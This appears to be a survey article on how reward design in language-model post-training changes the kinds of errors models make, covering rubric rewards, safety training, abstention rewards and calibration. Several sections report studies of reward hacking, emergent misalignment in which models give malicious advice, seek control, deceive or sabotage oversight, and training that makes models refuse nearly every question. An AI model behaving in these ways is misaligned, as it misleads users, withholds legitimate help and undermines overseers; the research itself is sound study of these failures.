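| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

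Halving the weight on the relevance reward cut flagged factual errors from 24% of sentences to 14%, but raised flagged relevance errors from 36% of clauses to 57.5%. Wu and colleagues think the relevance reward discourages the language model from using background material from the passages. Using more of that material makes answers more accurate but less relevant to the question. They read 30 answers and found that 24 fitted this pattern.

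They also removed each reward model in turn and scored the results on a separate set of 500 questions:

| Reward models used | Clauses with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| Relevance removed | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
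| Facts removed | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| Completeness removed | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

When trained without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages, and its answers nearly doubled in length. When trained without the factual reward, it answered briefly and directly, ignored the passages and made things up. Its sentences contained more factual errors than they had before reinforcement learning, so leaving this type of error out of the reward made it more common.

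These scores deserve somewhat less weight because the reward models that trained each system also graded it, and they were not very accurate. The relevance model classified 69.6% of clauses correctly, and the factual model 77.8% of sentences. The completeness model picked the fuller of two answers 70.9% of the time. The ordinary preference model matched labelers' choices in only 57.2% of pairs, compared with about 70% for InstructGPT's, so some of the extra irrelevance under ordinary RLHF may come from a noisy reward rather than from what labelers wanted. T5-large is also small and old by current standards. Because the passages already contained the facts, factual errors here were mostly failures to use a source rather than failures to recall a fact.

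### Multi-part rewards in larger models

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, which answered without being given any passages. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. The reward could include the share of claims that were supported (accuracy), the number of supported claims (detail), and whether an AI judge rated the answer better than the starting model's (relevance). The reward used no human feedback, so this was not RLHF.

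| Parts of the reward | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the starting model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

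Rewarding accuracy alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but GPT-4o, used as a separate judge, rated the answers worse than the originals. Chen and colleagues attribute this to true statements that had little to do with the question. Asked who Leon Wildes is, one early version of the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance removed most of this problem with almost no loss of accuracy. The trade-off that Wu and colleagues found in T5-large reappeared in a newer model with a different task and different judges, although Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also combines a reward for factual accuracy with rewards for general quality and format and a penalty for length.

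Many developers now write a rubric for each prompt, a checklist that may have dozens of criteria. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually their weighted sum. In principle this allows finer control over errors than three reward models do, but a rubric only affects the errors that its criteria mention. In the rubrics examined in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that checked for mistakes or unwanted content.

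Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, using rubrics with lopsided weights and a fairly reliable AI judge. Three stronger models compared its answers with those from before training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Omissions had become rarer, while false and irrelevant statements had become more common. The researchers acknowledge that the link between these changes and the rubrics' weights is a correlation, and they trained each configuration only once.

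However, one of their results shows that optimization can make a model's failures more frequent without much change in their mix. They collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that all three stronger judges rejected, and sorted them by cause. In 36% the answer met only part of the criterion, in 35% the judge credited something the answer did not state, and in 29% the judge accepted something only loosely related. With a weak judge, such cases became much more frequent as training went on, but these proportions barely changed.

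When a reward is a weighted sum of criteria, an answer can make up for missing the most important point by covering easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this on medical consultations with Qwen3-4B. Training on summed criteria raised the model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Even before training, adding the name of a relevant item to an answer raised its reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the answer's most important advice lowered it by 0.9.

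The researchers then grouped the same criteria, word for word, so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the decline. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none, so verbosity alone does not explain the decline. A stronger KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. The best version, which also cancelled a group's credit if the answer had a specified serious fault, reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model. AI judges did all the scoring. In dialogue and creative writing, they preferred the models trained on ordinary sums, so the decline depends on the subject. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which the gains from rubric training first rise and then decay on tasks unlike those in training.

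### When all failures earn the same reward

Basic RLVR, by contrast, does not distinguish between types of failure. In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that write Verilog, a language engineers use to describe circuits. A program must first obey the language's grammar, then follow its rules for building valid circuits, and finally behave as specified in a simulation. Liu and colleagues call failures at these stages syntactic, semantic and functional errors. The reward was 1 for a program that passed the simulation, plus 0.1 for presenting the answer in the right format, so the type of coding error did not affect the reward.

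They trained two versions of the K2-Think model, one that had previously had only supervised fine-tuning and one that had also had reinforcement learning on general problems. Each attempted 156 new problems ten times before and after the training:

| | Fine-tuned version, before | After | Version with earlier reinforcement learning, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic errors | 15.4% | 7.4% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
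| Semantic errors | 6.9% | 4.2% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Functional errors | 13.1% | 16.6% | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| Passes | 64.5% | 71.8% | 67.1% | 73.1% |
| Functional share of all errors | 37% | 59% | 43% | 62% |

Liu and colleagues propose that more programs failed in simulation after training because correcting syntax errors exposed existing design faults. A program with a syntax error is never simulated, so any design fault in it stays hidden. If training corrects the syntax but not the design, the same program moves from the first row of the table to the third. The totals support this explanation. In both versions, about 83% of the programs that reached the simulation passed before training and 81% afterwards, so the models' circuit designs were about as reliable as before.

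The result also does not contradict the odds equation, which leaves out transfer between questions. A model can learn correct syntax on problems it can solve, where correct syntax leads to a reward, and then use it on problems for which it cannot design a solution.

Liu and colleagues built a transition table to track how results changed on individual problems. They gave each problem the most common result of its ten attempts, with ties going to the earlier hurdle. Rows show results before training, columns show results after, and each cell gives the number of problems with that pair of results. They also separated functional errors on problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts from those on problems it never solved.

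For the version with earlier reinforcement learning, the table fits the idea of hurdles well. This version still usually passed all 107 problems that it had usually passed before. Of the 156 problems, 135 stayed in the same category, 19 improved and two got worse. The fine-tuned version was far less stable, with 46 problems improving and 34 getting worse. The largest group to change category was 21 problems that went from syntax errors to passes, but 13 others went from usually passing to functional failure, with no attempt passing. Hidden design faults cannot explain those 13, because the model's earlier programs for them had worked. Some of the rise in functional errors for this version was therefore a real loss of ability, which the overall percentages do not show.

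The same shift can also occur without reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter coding model with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on Verilog examples. In the fine-tuned version, syntactic and semantic errors had fallen by 58.7 percentage points, while functional errors had risen by 4.4. Any training that teaches a model to avoid failing early in a task is likely to make later failures a larger share of those that remain. RLHF could have the same effect, for example if a model starts answering questions it used to refuse and gets them wrong.

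### Harmful answers and needless refusals

Safety training has to balance harmful answers against needless refusals. OpenAI's earlier method taught models to decide from the prompt whether to comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows this method failing on a question about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed instructions when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when a more suspiciously worded version asked for the same information.

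Their alternative scores the answer instead of the apparent intention behind the prompt. One reward model rates its safety from 0 to 1, with intermediate scores for borderline or mild violations. Another rates its helpfulness from 0 to 1, counting useful alternatives and clear explanations of a refusal as well as direct help. The two scores are multiplied:

$$\text{reward} = \text{helpfulness} \times \text{safety}$$

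Suppose someone asks for dangerous instructions, and the reward for a response is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. With invented numbers, full instructions score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A curt refusal scores 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal that offers safe alternatives scores 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. A vague answer that gives away a little too much scores 0.6 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.3. Multiplying the scores prevents an answer's helpfulness from making up for its danger, which adding them would allow. Because a mild violation gets a higher reward than a severe one, the failures that remain should tend to be mild.

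Yuan and colleagues tested a new safety training method by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training but differed from o3 in many other ways. In the first comparison, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the model with the new training was safer when the user's intent was unclear. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale, mostly because it offered warnings and alternatives instead of bare refusals.

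An AI grader then rated how harmful the unsafe answers were. In both comparisons, the new method made ratings of moderate or high severity less common among these answers, and ratings of low or negligible severity more common. The clearest figures come from 620 prompts related to biological risks, where 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

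Severe failures also became rarer among all answers. This matters because the percentages above would improve if a model merely added mild failures to the same number of severe ones. There was some reason to suspect this, since the model in the controlled comparison became slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, and Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly mild. Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior. The share they called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled comparison and by half in the comparison of released models.

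This result is among the better evidence that a change in reward can make the remaining failures less serious, though it comes from the company that developed the method. The training uses reward models, as RLHF does, but they apply a written safety policy, and Yuan and colleagues describe no human preference comparisons used to build them, so the result is not a test of ordinary RLHF. Later work has pursued the same goal by other means. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, so that it still refuses but includes explanations and safe alternatives.

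### Faults that spread to other questions

In all of these experiments, developers chose which faults to reward or penalize. Training can also change behavior that nobody scored. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

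*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Training on subtly wrong advice produced slightly more such responses than training on obviously wrong advice.

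The kind of fault in the training data also affected the kind that appeared elsewhere. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Obvious errors in training led to more absurd or satirical answers than subtle ones.

Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their result alone provides little evidence about RLHF. Wang and colleagues came closer to RLHF by training o3-mini with reinforcement learning and an AI grader that rewarded wrong answers. Misalignment spread again, even though the model received only a score for each answer and no examples to copy. The misalignment was weaker in the ordinary o3-mini than in a version without safety training. This was still not RLHF, since it used no human preferences and the grader was designed to reward wrong answers.

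Wang and colleagues explain the spread by what the model learned in pretraining. Text on the internet includes many villains and sarcastic characters, and a model that learns to imitate one of them will give bad advice about cars and do other things such a character might do. They found directions in the model's internal activity corresponding to such characters. Strengthening one of them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 62%.

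The effect has limits, however. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared only once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated it, although some related misbehavior persisted for longer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the strength of the misalignment varied between test questions, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training could partly predict which questions would be affected.

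The case most like an ordinary training accident is a model learning to exploit a flawed reward. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding problems. It showed no broad misalignment on their main test, but it became more prone to deception, hallucination and sabotaging oversight. RLHF might have similar side effects if labelers reward answers whose faults they can't see, but none of these experiments tested that.

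## Training experiments that reward admitting ignorance

Developers can set the scores for a wrong answer and for an abstention. The difference between them affects whether a model that doesn't know an answer scores higher by guessing or by abstaining.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −*c* and an abstention 0. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

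This exceeds the 0 for abstaining only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 50%. If the penalty is three times the reward, the threshold is 75%.

For example, a model faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 40 of them, 60% on another 30 and 20% on the last 30, and it can tell which are which. The expected results are:

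| Cost of a wrong answer | Answers if its chance exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 16 | 30 |
| 3 | 75% | 36 | 4 | 60 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but its failures change from wrong answers to abstentions. As the penalty rises, avoiding each wrong answer also means losing more right ones. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removes 24 wrong answers and loses 6 right ones, all lucky guesses. Raising it from 1 to 3 removes only 12 more wrong answers and loses 18 right ones.

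### Scoring that pays for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks match the first row of that table. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit for admitting ignorance, but its grading scale may still rank such a response below one that contains made-up facts. Developers who train models to do well on these tests therefore have a reason to train them to guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

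"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces hallucinations to pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the text contains no pattern the model could use to work them out. Post-training could teach the model to withhold these answers, but scoring that rewards guessing discourages this.

Their remedy is to print a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1−*t*) points for a wrong answer, which is the formula above solved for *c*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. (The preprint lists 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Evaluators could then check whether a model abstains more as the stated threshold rises. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes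 hallucinations* (2026). The preprint's case rests on incentives and a survey of benchmarks, so training experiments are needed to show whether models respond to these incentives.

### A third level of reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with two different rewards, using group relative policy optimization, which compares each answer with others sampled for the same question. The binary reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so abstentions and mistakes scored the same. The three-level reward gave an abstention 0 instead, so answering earned more on average than abstaining only when the model had a better than 50% chance of being right. The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with web pages to consult. The models were tested on CRAG as well as NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue,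 the last two of which require combining several facts. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, and a larger model checked the replies against an answer key.

Suppose the model responds to a question twice, once by abstaining and once with a wrong answer. Both responses score −1 under the binary reward, so neither beats the average and training changes nothing. Under the three-level reward, the abstention scores above the average, so training makes abstaining more likely. In larger groups, an abstention scores above the average when wrong answers outnumber right ones and below it when the reverse is true. The method therefore applies the 50% threshold without anyone estimating the model's chance of being right.

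On CRAG, the percentages were:

| Reward in training | With web pages: right | Wrong | Abstained | Without web pages: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Binary | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| Three-level | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

Without web pages, binary training eliminated abstentions and, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts, replaced most of them with wrong answers. Right answers rose by 2.7 points and wrong answers by 12.7. With web pages, the three-level reward produced half as many wrong answers as the binary reward. The model trained with three levels also abstained mostly where it should. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and answered the rest wrongly, whereas the binary-trained model was wrong on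 nearly all of them.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. When right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, an abstention reward of *a* sets the confidence threshold for answering at (1+*a*)/2, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced right answers by 1.1 points and wrong answers by 7.5. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6. The number of right answers lost for each wrong answer removed rose with the threshold, as it does in the worked example.

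Because the two main runs differ only in the score for abstaining, they provide some of the clearest evidence that a reward can change the kind of failure a model produces. But the score came from an answer key, so this is RLVR, not RLHF. Wei and colleagues include a comparison model labeled RLHF but don't explain whose preferences it learned from. Averaged over the four benchmarks with documents to consult, that model abstained on 7.5% of questions, compared with 8.2% for the untrained model.

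Results depend on the algorithm and the grader as well as the reward. Wei and colleagues used DPO to train a model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer on questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. After training, the model still answered 43.7% of CRAG questions wrong and abstained on 5.8%, almost the same as before. They attribute this to the fixed set of pairs, which no longer matched the model as it changed. When they collected new pairs after each round, wrong answers fell to 29.5% by the third round but rose again in the fourth.

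When Wei and colleagues replaced the grading model with a simple matching rule, the three-level reward produced a model that abstained on 96.4% of questions and got none right. Such a rule probably rejects many right answers because of their wording. This makes answering riskier than it should be, so training pushes the model to abstain.

### How much to pay for an abstention

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested a range of abstention rewards on two smaller models, Qwen-3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B. They used MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

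| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Qwen-3-4B | Granite-3.3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, four options only | | 67.5 / 32.5 / – | 46.8 / 53.2 / – |
| Untrained, "I don't know" added | | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
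| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 |

With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and it abstained on 41.0% of questions. Part of that fall came from adding a fifth option, to abstain. Compared with the untrained model given the same option, the trained model gave 17.0 percentage points fewer wrong answers but also 17.4 points fewer right ones, which is a poor trade unless wrong answers do serious harm. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

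The same reward led Granite to abstain on every question. Under the formula, a model that can't distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong should abstain on all of them if its average accuracy is below the 65% threshold. This may explain the result, since Granite's average is 47%, while Qwen's is just above the threshold at 67.5%. Jha and colleagues suggest instead that the larger model is better at predicting which questions it can answer, and two models are too few to separate these explanations. At the other end of the table, where the reward for abstaining is −0.5, a model gains nothing by abstaining because even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Neither model abstained at that setting.

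The method did not teach Granite to abstain on open-ended mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25 raised its correct answers from 46.0% to 66.0%, but the model never abstained. Jha and colleagues attribute the lack of abstentions to insufficient exploration. Before training, Granite had abstained on only 0.03% of these problems. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight attempts would contain an abstention, so training had almost no abstentions to reinforce.

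They therefore fine-tuned the model first on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, this version answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. It gave half as many wrong answers as the untrained model, but its share of right answers was 11 percentage points lower. Compared with the model trained only with reinforcement learning, its share of right answers was 31 points lower and its share of wrong answers was 8 points lower.

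### The abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that the three-level reward can also make a model too cautious. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer NaturalQuestions from memory:

| Reward in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Binary | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Three-level | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
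| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

With binary training, the model learned to answer many more of these questions correctly. The three-level reward did not produce that gain, because of what Gao and colleagues call the abstention trap. Early in training the model fails often, so many of the groups that contain an abstention contain wrong answers but no right one. In those groups an abstention earns more than the average reward, so training makes abstaining more common. The model then makes fewer attempts and finds fewer right answers. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, for example, a group with seven attempts has no right answer 48% of the time, while a group with four has none 66% of the time. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the replies earn the same reward and learning stops. In the runs with the smallest batches, the model came to abstain 100% of the time.

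The threshold formula doesn't predict this because it assumes a fixed chance of success. Abstaining is the right choice when that chance is 10%, but practice might have raised it.

KARL changes both the reward for abstaining and the training schedule. If any attempt in a group succeeds, an abstention gets −1, the same as a wrong answer; if none does, it gets 1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a simple reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else. The model learns nothing from groups with no right answer under this reward, so they cannot push it towards abstaining. The other half use the new reward, so the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward, and the model learns to abstain on questions it still consistently gets wrong.

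Both halves of the first stage were necessary. When Gao and colleagues used only the simple reward in that stage, the model stopped abstaining and did not start again in the second stage, for the same reason that Granite never abstained on mathematics. When they used only the new reward, right answers ended at 36.0%. However, KARL does encourage some poor guesses. If the model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 57% of the time, and KARL then penalizes abstaining on that question. This may be why KARL leads to more wrong answers than the three-level reward.

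The severity of the trap depends on the setup. When Wei and colleagues trained the same model on CRAG and tested it on NaturalQuestions without documents, the three-level reward cut wrong answers from 49.2% to 30.9%, while correct answers stayed at about 44%.

The problem is worse for search agents, which look things up over several steps before they answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia, giving it a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for refusing. When the agent had no earlier training in search, a reward of only 0.05 for refusing led it to refuse 99.9% of questions. In theory, any chance of success above 5% would have justified trying, but refusing takes only one step, while searching takes many and the agent had not yet learned to do it well.

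Their remedy bases the reward for refusing each question on how often an earlier version of the agent answered it correctly. If that version succeeded with probability *p*, refusing earns 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1 and smaller values make the agent more willing to answer. The method also lowers the reward for refusing when the agent refuses more often than expected. Ignoring this adjustment, at γ = 0.2 answering has the higher expected reward once the chance of being right exceeds about 25%. In an agent that had first learned to search from a stronger model's examples, the method raised the share of right answers among attempted questions from 55.9% to 66.2%, but lowered the share among all questions from 55.2% to 52.9%. Zhang and colleagues warn that tying refusals to past success could make an agent refuse more questions about minority cultures or less widely spoken languages,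 which models tend to know less about.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts for difficulty. It adds 1 − 2*p* to the training signal for an abstention, where *p* is the share of attempts in the group that succeeded. This term changes sign at 50%, so it encourages abstaining more strongly on hard questions and discourages it more strongly on easy ones, but leaves the threshold at 50%. In a single training run, this method beat the ordinary three-level reward on 17 of 31 test sets.

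### Replacing the answer key with retrieved documents

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, scored answers without an answer key. They collected web pages relevant to each prompt and had an AI checker look for contradictions between the pages and the model's whole answer. The reward was 0 if the checker found any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Since "I don't know" contradicts nothing, it received the same reward as a correct answer.

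The threshold formula implies that a model trained with this reward should never risk an answer, but the KL penalty keeps it answering. Right answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so by the odds equation, training makes wrong answers rarer without changing the relative odds of the other two on a given question. Suppose the starting model is right 60% of the time on one question, wrong 35% and abstains 5%. If training removed all the wrong answers, it would be right 92% of the time. On a question where it starts at 2% right, 88% wrong and 10% abstaining, it would abstain 83% of the time. The model therefore abstains more on questions it is unlikely to get right, even though the reward doesn't measure that likelihood.

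The results fit this account. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and it abstained on 55.2% of questions. On GPQA, which tests difficult science, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%. The model gave slightly fewer right answers when it could abstain, but training had changed only when it answered, not its ability to answer correctly. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess regardless, it did as well as before, with 20.6% right on PopQA, compared with 20.2%, and 48.8% on GPQA, compared with 48.2%.

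This reward also works on longer texts. Gao and colleagues concede that their own method, which uses three fixed outcomes, is poorly suited to them. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The trained model mostly left out claims it would otherwise have made up. But when Chen and colleagues set the KL penalty too low, the model earned reward by writing short, uninformative answers.

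In a comparison closer to ordinary RLHF, they trained the same model with an AI judge that rated overall quality from 0 to 10, and the share of false claims in its biographies rose from 76.2% to 80.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1. Human labelers might do better, but unless they notice the error, they have no reason to prefer "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer. An answer key or retrieved documents can reveal such errors.

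### The price in right answers

Whether teaching a model to abstain appears to reduce its right answers depends on the comparison. KARL's model got 4.0 more questions right per 100 than the untrained model, but 13.6 fewer than the one that Gao and colleagues trained with the binary reward. The second comparison is the fairer measure of how many right answers are lost to abstention, because both models had reinforcement learning on the same questions. The table makes that comparison, per 100 questions, wherever the experiments allow it. The last column divides the right answers lost by the wrong answers avoided. The exchange is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong answer, divided by the benefit of a right one, is greater than this ratio.

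| Experiment | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Worthwhile if a wrong answer costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-level reward, CRAG with web pages | 3.7 | 20.1 | 0.18 |
| Three-level reward, four benchmarks with documents | 7.8 | 28.9 | 0.27 |
| Three-level reward, NaturalQuestions from memory | 21.4 | 32.2 | 0.66 |
| KARL, NaturalQuestions from memory | 13.6 | 27.0 | 0.50 |
| Search agent, reward set for each question | 2.3 | 15.7 | 0.15 |

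Each trade in the table reduces wrong answers by more than it reduces right ones, so it would benefit someone for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. A benchmark that counts only right answers would score each trade as a loss, which is the obstacle Kalai and colleagues describe.

### Rewarding stated confidence

A model could avoid this price by always answering and attaching a probability that the answer is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduces a reward for this, called RLCR. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

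$$y - (q - y)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the model's answer has a chance *p* of being correct, its average reward is highest, at *p*², when it states *q* = *p*. At a chance of 70%, stating 70% earns an average of 0.49, while claiming certainty earns 0.40. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also earns more by finding answers that are more likely to be correct.

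The choice of penalty affects whether a model can benefit from answering wrongly on purpose. Another standard rule uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, which also favors accurate confidence. But when this score is added to the reward for a right answer, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.31 if it states its confidence accurately, and earns 0 if it gives a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier penalty prevents this because it can never exceed 1, the reward for a right answer.

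*Beyond Binary Rewards* confirms the difference on a toy prediction task. With the logarithmic rule, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so its calibration was almost perfect but its accuracy was zero. With the Brier rule, it kept making real predictions, got 34.4% right and had an average gap of 0.02 between confidence and accuracy.

If a model states its confidence accurately, readers can apply their own thresholds, though this helps only those who pay attention to the number. Someone for whom a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good can ignore everything below 75%, while someone who only wants a lead to follow up can read it all. Wei and colleagues point out that a model that states its confidence still gives false answers to questions beyond its knowledge, which a model that abstains avoids.

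## Comparisons before and after post-training: confidence and avoidance

Training experiments show how a chosen reward affects errors. Researchers study the effects of developers' ordinary post-training by asking a base model and the finished model built from it the same questions. The two share their pretraining, so any difference in their errors comes from post-training or from how the researchers asked. The design can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because most finished models went through several kinds of post-training.

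Models are hard to compare before and after post-training because the two versions are usually prompted differently. A base model continues text, so researchers often show it a few sample questions with answers before the one they want answered. A post-trained model is trained to respond to chat messages. Unless researchers test both formats, they can mistake a difference between prompts for an effect of training.

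### Calibration before and after RLHF

To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives 40 answers at 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points in the first group and zero in the second. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.09.

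The best-known early comparison, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), found that the base model and the RLHF version did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. But calibration was worse after post-training, so the model's probabilities were a poorer guide to which answers to trust. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites this result as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF can damage calibration even when accuracy improves.

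Post-training also made GPT-4 better at avoiding common falsehoods. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's web page announcing the model, reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite such errors. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the gap was large after RLHF.

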